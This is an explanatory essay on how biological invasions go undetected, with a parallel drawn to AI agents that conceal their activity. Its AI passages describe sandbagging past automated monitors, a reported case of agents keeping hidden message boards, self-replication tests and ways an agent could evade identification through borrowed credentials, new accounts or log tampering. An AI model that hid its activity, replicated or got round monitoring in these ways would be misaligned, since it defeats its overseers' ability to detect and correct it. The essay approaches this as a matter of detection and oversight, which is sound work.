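# Undetected Biological Invasions and Deliberate Concealment by AI Agents

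## What is a detection lag, and what is being compared?

A biological invasion begins when people carry a species, on purpose or by accident, into a new region, where it breeds and spreads. Ecologists reconstruct invasions from records such as museum specimens and field surveys. These records often start late, sometimes years after the species arrived, because people mistake it for something else or because there are too few individuals to find.

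AI agents raise a related problem. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take many actions towards a goal without a person directing each one. Like a foreign snail, an agent can go unnoticed because nobody is looking in the right place. An agent can also choose an action because it makes discovery less likely, which a snail cannot do. Ecologists have dated whole populations that lived unrecorded, whereas the AI cases concern particular things that agents hid. Nobody has yet found a hidden, self-sustaining population of agents.

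### Detection lag and lag phase

A detection lag is the time between a population's establishment in a place and its first recognition there. A population is established when it reproduces and sustains itself. For an intruder in a computer system, security specialists measure the lag from entry and call the number of days before detection the dwell time.

A lag phase is a period in which an established population grows or spreads little, whether or not anyone has detected it. Suppose a foreign snail establishes itself in a pond in 2000, stays at a few dozen animals until 2012 and then multiplies, and an angler recognises it in 2015. The lag phase lasted 12 years and the detection lag 15. If a student had identified the snail in 2003, the detection lag would have been 3 years but the lag phase still 12, because only the detection lag depends partly on who is watching the pond.

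Published figures often don't separate the lag phase from detection lag, so some of the reported lag phase is probably detection lag. *The impacts of biological invasions*, a 2025 review, cites lag phases of 3 to 140 years across 197 non-native plants. But when few people are collecting specimens, the early part of steady growth looks flat in the records, and a late first record looks like a late start. *Short Lag Times for Invasive Tropical Plants*, a study of experimental plantings in Hawai'i, found delays about a tenth as long as those in earlier work. The difference may be due partly to the warmer climate and partly to the earlier estimates' reliance on herbarium specimens, which often overstate how long a plant took to start growing wild.

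The length of a detection lag also depends on whether it is measured from arrival or from establishment. In the glossary of IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses biodiversity, a lag phase starts at arrival, which can come long before establishment. Albano, Gallmetzer and colleagues (2017), in *Historical ecology of a biological invasion*, dated layers of mud off the Po delta in Italy and counted the shells of *Anadara transversa*, a North American clam first recorded in the northern Adriatic in 2000. The oldest shells lay in layers from the mid-1970s, but these early shells were rarely longer than 5 millimetres, and the clam breeds at about 10. Larvae kept arriving but died young, perhaps because of mercury and other metals in the sediment. Shells reached breeding size only in the late 1990s, when numbers rose about tenfold. The clam was therefore first recorded about 25 years after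 it arrived, but at most a few years after it became established.

Few invasions leave such clear records, so most detection lags are estimates with wide margins. *Report on the methodology applied by EFSA to provide a quantitative assessment*, from the European Union's food safety authority, gives a median time to detection of 10.6 years for the emerald ash borer, a beetle that kills ash trees, with a 90 per cent range of 2.8 to 18.8 years. For the Siberian silk moth, the median is 16.5 years and the range is 3.6 to 38.8.

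### How people watch AI agents

An AI agent leaves more evidence of its activity than an invasive clam does, at least while it runs where its developer expects it to. The main evidence is the transcript, which records the agent's reasoning, its actions and their results. Agents can produce far more of this text than people have time to read, so developers use automated monitors. These programs, often language models themselves, check an agent's work and flag anything suspicious. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes two designs. "Black box" monitors read a model's outputs and its written reasoning, while "white box" probes look for telltale patterns in the model's internal activity.

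Much of what researchers know about concealment comes from sandboxes, which are test computers or small networks isolated from real systems, where researchers can let an agent act and watch what it does. The researchers also invent the situation, which limits how far the results apply to ordinary use. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of dangerous AI behaviour on criteria including how well the findings would carry over to the real world, and no study earned a high grade on that criterion.

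### The five links of detection

For a population to be detected, five things have to happen, and each depends on the ones before it.

1. Someone searches where the population is. Sun, Everts and colleagues, in *Dark invasions as cryptic components of biological invasions*, list remote habitats and private land among the places where established species go unrecorded. A server that nobody monitors is the equivalent for an agent.
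2. The population leaves a signal. A fish may turn up in a net, or it may shed environmental DNA (eDNA), the genetic material that organisms release into water, soil or air. An agent may leave network traffic or an unusual load on a processor.
3. The signal enters a record. Someone has to take the water sample, or keep the computer's logs instead of deleting them.
4. Someone recognises the record for what it is. An invasive form of common reed spread in North America in plain view, because it belongs to the same species as the native reed and only genetic evidence told them apart. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, see a similar difficulty with agents that copy themselves: large transfers of model files are routine in the AI industry, so a log of one need not look odd.
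5. The recognition reaches someone who acts. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems beyond human control, note that the cloud companies able to see many of the traces are not the organisations now watching for this kind of risk.

A population goes undetected if any one of the five links fails. If each link held with a probability of 0.8, given that the earlier ones had held, all five would hold with a probability of 0.8⁵, or about one in three, so a survey with excellent equipment can still miss most of what is there. Ecologists define sensitivity as the probability that a search finds the target when the target is present. Sensitivity covers the signal, the recording and the recognition, but not the choice of where to search or whether anyone reads the report.

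Strictly, a detection lag ends when someone recognises the invasion. Any delay before the information reaches someone who acts on it is additional, and can be long. Kelsey Brock, an invasion scientist at the University of Wyoming, says in The Wildlife Society's *Are biological invasions slowing down* that an earlier job in Hawaii left her with a backlog of newly found species to report. Specialists have to identify each sample and verify the name, then someone has to publish the record and enter it in a database. Brock and her collaborators modelled these delays and found that they can make recent invasions look rarer than they are. For this reason, a dataset such as *Introduced and invasive alien species of Antarctica and the Southern Ocean Islands* has separate fields for the estimated date of introduction, the first observation and the first publication.

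### Three grades of hiddenness

The chain describes where detection fails. To explain why it fails, it helps to grade hiddenness by how much it depends on the search itself.

The lowest grade is passive non-detection, which means going unnoticed without doing anything in response to a search. Ecologists name two common forms. In a cryptic invasion, people mistake the invader for a native or for another, known invader, as they did with the reed. A sleeper population is an established one that persists at low density until a change in conditions lets it multiply. Software can also go unnoticed passively. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns of copies of an agent that keep running after their owner believes it has shut them down.

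Learned or selected avoidance is behaviour or appearance that makes detection less likely and that arose because individuals learned it or because searching removed those without it. A rat that stays away from traps after narrowly escaping one has learned avoidance. If gardeners pull up every conspicuous weed, the survivors will tend to be inconspicuous, even though no weed did anything to hide. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) predicts that the same selection would occur among AI systems that copy themselves, because copies that happen to evade detection better would outlast and replace the others. No such case has been observed yet.

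Deliberate concealment is action chosen because it lowers the chance that a particular observer will notice. The term does not imply consciousness. It applies to a model that underperforms on a safety test subtly enough to get past an automated monitor. According to AISI, models can do this when instructed to. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites*, reported that OpenAI's agents kept hidden message boards on wikis and university websites, which may be a case from outside the laboratory.

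The grades can look alike from the outside. An empty trap may mean that there are few rats, or that the rats avoid traps. Similarly, AISI's monitors sometimes could not tell deliberate underperformance by AI models from honest mistakes, which models make more often on harder tasks. A claim of deliberate concealment therefore needs evidence of why the agent acted as it did, as well as evidence that somebody failed to notice.

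### Why anyone discusses hidden populations of agents

A single agent that hides something is a problem for whoever runs it, but the comparison with invasive species also depends on the idea that agents might reproduce. The best-known statement of that idea dates from November 2024, when METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, published a threat model called rogue replication, in which agents copy themselves, acquire computers to run on and evade attempts to shut them down. Such a population would have no single off switch, so stopping it would mean finding every copy, much as clearing an island of rats means finding every breeding pair. The population could keep growing for as long as the detection lag lasted.

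At the time this was mostly a scenario, but models have since come much closer to it in tests. AISI's RepliBench tests break replication into simplified tasks. The best model's success rate on 11 of these tasks rose from under 5 per cent in early 2023 to over 60 per cent by summer 2025. The models did worst at the late stages, which involve copying themselves onto new computers and staying there, and AISI judged them unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

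In May 2026 Air and colleagues, at the research group Palisade, tested the whole sequence by telling models to break into a vulnerable machine and set up a working copy of an AI model there. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent of the runs in which it did not refuse, compared with 6 per cent for Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier. The model they installed was a smaller, freely downloadable one, because they had no access to their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). One downloadable model copied itself in 33 per cent of runs. In a separate trial, it spread to three further machines in 2 hours 41 minutes without human help, with each copy making the next.

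Palisade's target machines were easy to attack because each had a single simple weakness and no defences, and the instructions named the target. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared such environments to soft jelly and added that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network at every step would be very noticeable. Air and colleagues offer a partial reply. A copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while the median organisation needs 10 days to notice an intruder, so the copying could be finished before anyone checked the records that showed it.

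Model size may also be becoming less of an obstacle to replication. In August, Clark (2026) described in *Import AI 467* a research prototype that used AI models to spread and ran them on the computers it had taken over. In October, Anthropic tested small models with under 30 billion parameters. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, these models could do the individual steps of replication but struggled to finish the sequence, while stronger models finished it in simplified tests. Anthropic thought that small models might replicate on their own by the end of 2026. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) reported that Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in Anthropic's post.

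These tests all measured whether models can replicate, not whether they would try without being told to. AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations up to 2025. Uuk and colleagues, who looked only at systems from before mid-2025, rated the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies available to them gave conflicting results. The 2026 results make that rating outdated for capability in the laboratory, but it still applies outside the laboratory.

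No self-sustaining hidden population of AI agents is known. In June 2026, Bollinger and colleagues could point to hundreds of reports of deceptive or otherwise worrying behaviour, but no confirmed case of an AI system operating outside human control. Agents have since broken into other people's systems and out of their own test environments. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026), written in October with those incidents in view, still classed full escape as hypothetical. An undiscovered population would also produce no confirmed cases. The better reason to doubt that one exists is that a copy needs a computer with enough graphics memory to run the model, and Air and colleagues think that finding such machines, reachable and poorly defended, is probably the main obstacle.

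## How does an invader pass for a species that belongs?

Cryptic invasions, in which people see the invader but do not recognise it as foreign, take two forms. In an intraspecific invasion, a foreign lineage spreads within the native range of its own species, so someone who identifies the species correctly still misses the invasion. In an interspecific invasion, people mistake the invader for another species. For example, biologists in southern California recorded the Mediterranean mussel as the native mussel for many decades, and biologists in Tasmania at first mistook a Japanese seastar for a local one.

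The whitefly *Bemisia tabaci* is really a group of species that even specialists cannot reliably tell apart by eye. *An Extensive Field Survey Combined with a Phylogenetic Analysis* uses field collections and genetic markers to trace two foreign species in the group across China, where they have displaced native whiteflies.

Nobody knows how common cryptic invasions are, because researchers can count only the ones that have been detected. Specialists suspect that they are much more common than recorded, and that some apparently sudden expansions began with an unnoticed foreign lineage. The common reed in North America, one of the most thoroughly studied cases, fits that description.

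### The common reed in North America

The common reed, *Phragmites australis*, is a tall grass of marshes, lakes and riverbanks. It has grown in North America for at least 40,000 years. Botanists in the 1800s usually described it as rare or uncommon, but by the early 1900s they reported that it was spreading. The science journalist Milius writes in *Cryptic Invasion* that botanists became alarmed in the 1970s at how far it had spread into new territory and at the dense patches that crowded out other plants. By 2002 it grew throughout the mainland United States and southern Canada.

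One explanation was that people had changed the wetlands in ways that favoured the reed, through pollution, altered water flow or saltier soil. Some botanists suspected a foreign strain instead but had no good evidence for one. Ordinary fieldwork was unlikely to provide any, because the foreign plants looked much like the native ones and grew in marshes where reeds had always grown.

Saltonstall, in *Cryptic invasion by a non-native genotype of the common reed, Phragmites australis* (2002), tested the idea by sequencing two stretches of chloroplast DNA from 283 recent samples from around the world and 62 herbarium specimens collected in North America before 1910, before reports of the reed's expansion began to appear. Chloroplast DNA is a good marker of descent because it changes slowly and passes down through the mother. Saltonstall found 27 haplotypes, or distinct sequences, worldwide.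 Eleven occurred only in North America and shared five mutations that set them apart from all the others. Haplotype M had none of the five, and its closest relatives grew in Europe, Asia and Africa.

Among the old specimens, M appeared at only 4 of the 62 sites, all between Connecticut and Maryland. Its share of the North American samples rose from 6.4 per cent before 1910 to 61.5 per cent after 1960, while the share of the 11 native haplotypes fell from 83.9 to 31.3 per cent. In Connecticut and Massachusetts, most herbarium specimens from the 19th century were native, but by 1940 every sample was M. Saltonstall resampled all the New England sites where botanists had collected reeds in the 19th century and found no native reeds.

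M was already present before 1910, so it could instead have been a native type that suddenly did well when people changed the landscape. Saltonstall thought an introduction more likely, because M's relatives were Eurasian and because North America's reeds had become genetically more like Europe's. She suggested that M arrived at one or more Atlantic ports early in the 19th century, possibly in ships' ballast, and stayed sparse for several decades before spreading, probably with the help of railway and road building. If so, the lag phase lasted several decades. The detection lag lasted nearly two centuries, and herbaria held specimens of the invader for more than 90 of those years.

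Once botanists could separate the lineages by their DNA, they could look for other differences. In *Salt tolerance underlies the cryptic invasion of North American salt marshes*, Vasquez, Glenn and colleagues (2005) grew the invasive lineage, M, and two native types in a greenhouse. M kept half its growth potential at four times the salt concentration that stopped the native types from growing. A photograph accompanying their work shows M beside native reeds that are plainly shorter and a lighter green. These differences were visible in at least some places, but until 2002 nobody had good reason to treat height and colour as signs of origin.

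The same thing may be happening with hornwort, a water plant that is a serious invader in New Zealand. *Phylogeography reveals a potential cryptic invasion in the Southern Hemisphere* reports that plants from South Africa and Australia are genetically very close to the New Zealand invader and grow just as vigorously. But the species is native to both countries, and a native species by definition cannot be invasive, so neither country classes it as a problem and shops there still sell it for aquariums.

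### Species of unknown origin

Saltonstall could not classify every reed as native or introduced. Reeds with haplotype I grew along the Gulf Coast both before 1910 and after 1960. The haplotype's closest relative is found only in Asia, so these reeds may have come from there, but nobody knows when, or whether people brought them.

Ecologists call a species cryptogenic when the evidence doesn't show whether it is native or introduced. A cryptogenic species may turn out to be native, so the term does not mean the same as "cryptic invader". The Royal Society of Biology's *In the wrong place at the wrong time* gives the example of the common periwinkle in eastern North America, which has no local fossils but also no recorded introduction. It also cites an estimate of about 100 cryptogenic species in San Francisco Bay, alongside about 300 known introductions.

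Biologists combine several kinds of evidence to settle such cases. A species is more likely to be foreign if it is missing from older collections and fossils, or if its range has large gaps that it could not have crossed on its own. Low genetic variety can be a sign that a few individuals founded the population. A parasite that lives only on a foreign host is almost certainly foreign too. Biologists have none of this evidence for many small or soft-bodied species.

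Biologists tend to treat a species as native by default when they have no category for unknown origin. *Deep Invasion Ecology and the Assembly of Communities in Historical Time* (Carlton 2008) lists 12 sources of error that lead people to undercount invaders. One is the "pseudoindigenous" species, an introduced species that people mistake for a native, often because a taxonomist described it as new to science in a place it had invaded. Carlton gives 94 examples of introduced species that taxonomists named in their home regions and then named again elsewhere, 159 times in all.

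A small European salt-marsh snail, *Myosotella myosotis*, received new names in Rhode Island, Peru, Bermuda, Australia and South Africa, among other places. In 1996 a specialist work on the snails of the western Atlantic reported that the South African population, which dated from the 1880s, was introduced. Marine scientists in South Africa overlooked the report, and the news did not reach the people who keep the country's species lists.

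Very small species get the least scrutiny, because many biologists assume that anything under about a millimetre spreads around the world naturally. San Francisco Bay has some 500 kinds of phytoplankton, which are microscopic drifting organisms. Phytoplankton researchers class none of them as foreign, although many of the same species have turned up in ships' ballast water.

### What happens when biologists check again

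When biologists re-examined these assumptions, the number of known non-native marine species rose from 90 to 333 in Hawaii, from 5 to 53 in the Galápagos, and from 29 to 129 in Argentina and Uruguay.

Mistaken identity explains only part of these increases. *Marine Bioinvasions of the Galapagos Islands* (Carlton and two colleagues, Aquatic Invasions, 2019) reports that 30 of the 48 species added to the Galápagos total were new discoveries from surveys that began in 2015. According to IFLScience's *The number of invasive species threatening the Galápagos Islands is way higher*, biologists already knew of another 17 but had thought they were native. A collector had found the last one in 1987, but nobody had identified it. So about a third of the increase came from reclassifying known species, and most of the rest came from searching places that nobody had searched properly before. Even the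 new surveys covered mainly harbour structures on two islands.

Old records mattered more in Argentina and Uruguay, where a 2002 survey had listed 31 introduced and 46 cryptogenic species. *Past and future of the marine bioinvasions along the Southwestern Atlantic* (Schwindt, Carlton and colleagues, 2020) first cut each figure to 29, then added 100 introduced species and 43 cryptogenic ones. Of the 100 introduced species added, 67 were already in literature older than the 2002 survey, and only 33 were new invasions.

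Whether biologists consider a species native can also depend on when they first surveyed the area. They surveyed the barnacles of the Galápagos in 1964, and in 1966 they found a large South American barnacle that ships had brought. If it had arrived a few years earlier, they would probably have assumed that it had drifted over from the mainland. They assume this of every other marine species that lives in both places, except an edible crab that people released on the islands in 1993. People probably brought some of those other species too, since it would be a strange coincidence if the only two they ever carried across both arrived after biologists had begun keeping lists.

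Sun and colleagues group these problems under the name "dark invasions", meaning the parts of biological invasions that the records miss. They describe six kinds of uncertainty, two of which concern identity. Taxonomic uncertainty covers misidentified species, hybrids and poorly classified groups. In New Zealand, for example, introduced mallards interbreed with native grey ducks, and the difficulty of telling the hybrids from grey ducks has hindered culling. Biogeographic uncertainty arises when nobody knows where a species lived before people moved it. Some plants reached parts of Europe before 1500, and one country may call such a plant foreign while its neighbour treats it as native.

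Scientists can also mistake a long-established species for a recent invader. They thought the microbe killing New Zealand's kauri trees had arrived recently, until genetic evidence suggested that it had been there since before European settlement. This mistake seems to be rarer than the reverse, partly because scientists assume by default that a species is native.

Sun and colleagues put taxonomic uncertainty near the start of the causal chain because it worsens the other kinds of uncertainty. People who believe a plant is native have no reason to search for it or blame it for damage.

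### Why a correction lasts

Saltonstall's marker will keep working because a reed cannot change its chloroplast DNA in response to the test, and the plants that grow from its roots or seeds carry the same sequence. Populations can still change over generations, as some weeds have come to resemble the crops around them. The marker also works on leaves dried a century ago.

The weak point in identifying a species by its DNA is the reference database. Sun and colleagues note that genetic databases are incomplete for many groups and regions. They also contain errors. GenBank, the large public database, does not require contributors to name the person who identified a specimen. One check found that 62 of 942 sequences from a single oyster genus had the wrong species name, and another found that up to a third of the entries for one group of green seaweeds were wrong. Researchers who relied on a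 GenBank match once reported an Asian barnacle on the shores of southern California, but the barnacle they had found was the native species.

Chloroplast DNA also comes only from the mother, so a test that relies on it would identify a hybrid with a native mother and a foreign father as native. But these are all human errors that better references and more markers can correct, and the reed does nothing to sustain them.

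### What an AI agent cannot change

People usually identify an AI agent by its account name, its login credentials and its pattern of activity. An agent with enough access may be able to change all of these by opening a second account, changing its working habits or using someone else's credentials, as human intruders do. An investigator who has learned to recognise one account may therefore not recognise the same agent after it makes these changes.

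An agent's closest equivalent to DNA is its model's weights. Copying leaves them unchanged, so an investigator can recognise an exact copy by its hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. But changing a single number in the file changes the hash, so the investigator can't use it to recognise a copy that someone has retrained even slightly. Comparing the weights themselves could still show that two models are closely related, but the investigator would need access to the computer that holds the file.

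An agent does not have to pass on its own weights when it replicates. In Palisade's replication tests, Claude Opus 4.6 installed a different model, so an investigator who identified the model on one of the machines would not have learned which model put it there. A botanist, by contrast, can learn the haplotype of a seedling's mother from the seedling's chloroplast DNA.

An AI agent's ancestry does not settle whether it belongs. A reed with haplotype M is foreign anywhere in North America, whereas one model can run thousands of authorised jobs and one unauthorised job in the same data centre, all with identical weights. The jobs differ only in permission, which depends on who started each one, what they wanted it to do and whether they still want it running. Evidence of permission has to come from people's records, because examining the model cannot provide it.

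The most promising markers are therefore records kept outside the agent, such as logs on a machine it cannot write to, an issuer's list of who holds which credential, and a cloud company's record of the processor time it has supplied. An agent can choose some of its behavior, but it cannot run a large model without using processors somewhere, and it cannot change records it has no access to. Such records are more like Saltonstall's herbarium sheets than her DNA sequences. The botanists who pressed those reeds did not know that there were two lineages, but the sheets were still useful a century later because nothing that happened in the marshes could alter them.

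A log is less secure evidence than a herbarium sheet, because an agent could tamper with it if the security around it fails. An agent can also influence what the log records in the first place. If it works under a borrowed credential, even a complete and unaltered log will record its actions under the wrong identity.

Some of the biologists' habits are useful even without a perfect marker. They could recognise the Galápagos barnacle as new because someone had listed the islands' barnacles two years earlier, and an organisation that keeps a list of its accounts and running programs can at least notice additions. A program whose origin nobody can establish is like a cryptogenic species. An administrator can usually ask colleagues whether the program is theirs. Assuming that it is would repeat the mistake that let 17 introduced species pass for natives in the Galápagos.

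## How can a population stay too sparse to find?

Some invaders go unrecorded because people see them but mistake them for natives. Others are so few that nobody comes across one. How long a sparse population stays undetected depends on how fast it grows and how hard people search, and a short calculation shows how the two combine.

### A model of the lag

Suppose a few animals establish themselves in a lake and multiply at a steady rate, and people have the same small chance of finding each animal in any year. At first, people are unlikely to find any because there are so few. As the population grows, so does the chance that someone finds at least one, until discovery is very likely.

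In symbols, the population after t years is N₀e^(rt), where N₀ is the number of founders and r is the growth rate per year. If people find each individual at a rate of θ per year, they make finds at a total rate of θN₀e^(rt). Adding this up from the start to year T gives the expected number of finds:

θN₀(e^(rT) − 1)/r

If the finds are independent, the probability that nobody has found anything yet is e raised to minus this number. That probability falls to one half when the expected number of finds reaches ln 2, or about 0.69. Solving for T gives the median detection lag, the time by which there is an even chance that someone has found the population:

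T = (1/r) · ln(1 + r·ln 2/(θN₀))

Suppose a population starts with ten founders and has a growth rate of 0.5, so it doubles about every 1.4 years. If θ is 0.00001, each animal has about a one in 100,000 chance of being detected in a given year. The median lag before detection is then about 16.3 years, by which time there are about 34,700 animals. Nine in ten such populations would be detected between 11 and 19 years after they began.

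Making the search ten times as sensitive cuts the lag to 11.7 years, and another tenfold improvement cuts it to 7.1. Each improvement saves about 4.6 years, so effort shortens the lag only logarithmically. It reduces the population at detection much more. The population at the median lag is N₀ + r·ln 2/θ, so a search that is ten times as sensitive detects the population at about 3,500 animals instead of 34,700, leaving far fewer to remove.

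The table gives the results for ten founders at three growth rates.

| Growth rate per year (r) | Finding rate per individual (θ) | Median lag | Doublings by then | Population by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00001 | 16.3 years | 11.8 | 34,700 |
| 0.5 | 0.0001 | 11.7 years | 8.4 | 3,500 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 2.1 years | 15.1 | 347,000 |
| 5 | 0.0001 | 1.6 years | 11.8 | 34,700 |
| 0 | 0.00001 | 6,900 years | 0 | 10 |
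| 0 | 0.0001 | 690 years | 0 | 10 |

For a fast-growing population, doublings are a better measure of the lag than years. At a growth rate of 5, people find the population after only 2.1 years, but by then it has doubled 15 times and is ten times as large as the slower one was when found. Tenfold better sensitivity brings discovery forward by about 3.3 doublings whatever the growth rate, which is 4.6 years for the slow population and five and a half months for the fast one. For AI agents that doubled every 30 to 60 minutes, the copying time in Palisade's tests, it would be roughly two to three hours.

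For a population that doesn't grow, the formula reduces to T = ln 2/(θN₀). Ten animals that only replaced themselves would have an even chance of staying hidden for 6,900 years, if they lasted that long. Ten times the search effort would cut this to 690 years. Extra searching therefore shortens the time to detection proportionally for a sleeper population, but only logarithmically for a growing one.

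The model leaves out several complications: small founding groups often die out by chance, growth rates change with the weather, and some individuals are much easier to catch than others.

### The spiny water flea

The spiny water flea, *Bythotrephes*, is a small predatory crustacean with a long tail spine. Biologists long believed that cargo ships brought it from Europe in their ballast water in the early 1980s. Nets first caught it in Lake Ontario in 1982, and it has since turned up in more than 300 North American lakes and rivers.

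In autumn 2009, the spiny water flea appeared in remarkable numbers in Lake Mendota, in Madison, Wisconsin. Sediment cores and museum specimens showed that it had probably lived there for at least a decade (Vander Zanden, Gorsky and colleagues, 2024, *Nine Lessons about Aquatic Invasive Species*). Researchers had routinely sampled the lake's plankton throughout that time, yet ecologists at first assumed the species had just arrived. The sleeper population multiplied after an unusually cool summer, which let it lay down a huge bank of resting eggs that have kept its numbers high.

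At times the lake held more than 1,000 water fleas per cubic metre. They ate *Daphnia*, crustaceans that graze on algae, and reduced *Daphnia* biomass by over 90 per cent. As a result, the water lost a metre of clarity. Restoring that clarity by keeping phosphorus out of the lake would cost an estimated $86.5 million to $163 million.

Unrecorded invasions are common in Wisconsin. The state's register lists about 8 per cent of its lakes as holding at least one of six invasive species, but researchers who surveyed a representative sample of 458 lakes estimated the true share at 39 per cent. Much of the gap is probably because nobody had checked many of the state's roughly 15,000 lakes. Lake Mendota is a more troubling case because its invasion was missed even though people were looking.

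Kontou, Ascough and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the history of the invasive spiny water flea in North America*, found a far longer lag in Ontario. They took sediment cores from seven lakes where nets had first caught the water flea between 2002 and 2006, and from four nearby lakes where nets had never caught it. They concluded from spines, DNA and radiocarbon that the species had established itself in the Great Lakes basin at least a century before 1982.

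The spines are made of chitin, which can last for thousands of years in mud. All seven lakes had spines in layers going back to at least the late 19th century, and the four comparison lakes had none. The researchers dated the layers by measuring lead-210, a radioactive form of lead that settles out of the air and halves every 22 years, so older mud contains less of it.

The researchers found DNA from the water flea in three of the four invaded lakes they tested, in layers older than the first net catches. In two of these lakes, the oldest DNA dated only from the late 1980s or the 1990s. In Leech Lake, it came from mud laid down between about 1867 and 1905, and the amount of DNA rose and fell almost exactly with the number of spines. The fourth lake yielded no DNA, although it had spines and nets had caught the animal there, so a lack of DNA in old mud is weak evidence that the animal was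 absent.

Other researchers had already reported spines in North American mud from before 1850, and radiocarbon dating answered the objection that recent spines might have worked their way down into older layers. Kontou and colleagues dated the spines themselves, pooling 62 to 143 for each measurement because a single spine weighs only 64 micrograms. Nuclear weapons tests sharply raised the amount of radiocarbon in the air from the 1950s, and the oldest batch of spines, from Leech Lake, had none of that excess, which indicates that they formed before the tests.

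Those animals must have lived before about 1954, almost three decades before anyone recorded the species in North America. Radiocarbon cannot narrow the date further. Lead dating put the same mud between 1905 and 1945, so the claim of a full century depends on the lead dates and on the layers having stayed in order. They probably did, because birch seeds and spruce needles from the same cores followed the known rise and fall of radiocarbon in the air, which they wouldn't have done if the mud had been thoroughly mixed.

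#### Why the nets missed it

Spiny water fleas generally go undetected below about one per two cubic metres, so a typical lake may hold several million before a net catches one. Monitoring covers fewer than 1 per cent of Ontario's inland lakes, and systematic monitoring in the study region began only in the 1980s. A net catches only what is swimming past that day, while a half-centimetre slice of mud usually holds five to ten years of remains, which is a large part of why the mud revealed animals that the nets had missed.

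Slow, steady growth is a poor explanation for a lag this long. With ten founders and θ at 0.00001, the model's population could grow by no more than about 6 per cent a year to stay hidden for a century. In good conditions, spiny water fleas can build up their numbers within a few months from as few as ten eggs, so something must have kept the population small for decades. This is consistent with the cores, in which spines stayed relatively scarce until the 1970s or 1980s and increased rapidly only from the 1990s.

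Kontou and colleagues suspect the weather, as in Mendota. The summer of 1992, after the eruption of Mount Pinatubo, was the region's coldest between 1878 and 2020, and the summer of 1982 was the third coldest. Both came just before or at the start of a rise in detections, and more typical summers followed. Summers that were warmer on average may then have helped the population grow. The timing is suggestive, but two cold years are limited evidence.

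New arrivals may also have helped by adding numbers or useful genes to a sparse resident population. Ships brought many other Eurasian species to the Great Lakes in the same period. If new arrivals did help, the old story of the 1980s would be partly right, since it would help explain the outbreak but not the first arrival.

#### Is it an invader at all?

Nobody knows whether people brought the spiny water flea to North America. Ships carrying solid ballast could have introduced it in the 19th century, and some ships were releasing ballast water into the Great Lakes by the 1880s. Inspectors have never found it in the ballast water of ocean-going ships, but they have sampled only a tiny fraction of it. Its resting eggs die after four to six hours of drying, and before the mid-20th century there were no canals or roads to carry it to the small inland lakes.

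It could instead have survived the last ice age in North America and spread from a few refuges when the glaciers melted. Birds could also have carried it from Eurasia in the past 10,000 years. That would have been very unlikely in any given year, but the chance adds up over thousands of years. Genetic studies put its arrival within those 10,000 years, which is too wide a range to decide the matter.

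If the species is native, it had long been present when people noticed it becoming common in the 1980s. Kontou and colleagues think managers should care more about why it became common. Stopping ships from bringing in more water fleas would do little about a population that was already there and had responded to a change in the weather.

### A clam smaller than the mesh

How sparse a population appears depends partly on the equipment used to sample it. *Anadara transversa*, the clam off the Po delta, went unrecorded for about 25 years partly because so few grew beyond 5 millimetres. The surveys that eventually found the species used dredges meant for edible clams. The finest dredge mesh was 6 millimetres, and most were 12 or 40, so nearly all the young clams would have fallen through. Albano and colleagues sieved their sediment cores through a 1-millimetre mesh.

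In the model's terms, θ was close to zero until the clams grew. More dredging with the same equipment would have helped little, but a finer sieve would have helped a great deal. The first recorded specimens were 10 to 31 millimetres long, large enough for people who were not mollusc specialists to identify.

In 2000, surveyors found large populations of the clam, with large individuals, along 200 kilometres of coast from Venice to Ancona. This suggested that the clam was not new, because a single recent arrival could hardly have spread so far so quickly.

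Albano and colleagues dated the cores using lead-210 and a method based on amino acids. Animals build their proteins from left-handed amino acids, which slowly turn into their right-handed mirror images after death, so the ratio of the two shows roughly how long ago an animal died. The researchers measured this ratio in 495 shells of a common native clam from the same layers, and calibrated the method by radiocarbon-dating 11 shells. The lead-210 and amino acid methods are open to different errors, but their dates agreed well.

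Mixing also blurs the dates less off the Po than in Leech Lake, Ontario. Mud off the Po built up by more than 2 centimetres a year, so even a well-mixed layer 20 centimetres thick blurs the dates by less than a decade. In Leech Lake, 10 centimetres of mud covers most of a century, and moving a spine down by 2 centimetres could make it look about two decades older. It therefore mattered a lot that Kontou and colleagues could date the spines directly.

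An earlier arrival date can also change the explanation of how a species arrived. *Anadara* clams more likely reached the Adriatic by ship than as young clams carried with farmed mussels from Turkey, because Turkey began farming mussels only in the 1990s, about 20 years after the first shells. Someone who took the first record, in 2000, as the date of arrival could not have ruled out the mussels.

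### Do tropical fruit flies live in California?

Nobody has an archive like lake mud for California's fruit flies, and entomologists have argued for more than 30 years about whether several tropical species live there permanently. The flies are among the world's most destructive fruit pests. When the state's traps catch one, officials start an eradication campaign and declare success if the traps catch no more for about three fly generations.

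Trappers and inspectors found 17 fruit fly species in California between 1954 and 2012. In *From trickle to flood*, Papadopoulos, Plant and Carey (2013) argue that at least five of these species, and perhaps nine or more, have become established, most of them in populations too small for traps to detect reliably. Officially, only the olive fly has. The paper's list of established species also includes the Mediterranean fruit fly (or medfly), the Mexican fruit fly and the oriental fruit fly. James Carey, an entomologist at the University of California, Davis, had argued since the 1990s that such populations existed. The state's scientific advisers already disagreed about this at the time, a former county agricultural commissioner told the Los Angeles Times (2013).

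#### The case for resident flies

Papadopoulos and colleagues rely mainly on how often flies reappear in the same places. They divided the map into squares 14 kilometres wide. Once traps in a Los Angeles square had caught an oriental fruit fly, the estimated probability of another catch there was 0.45 within one year and 0.94 within ten.

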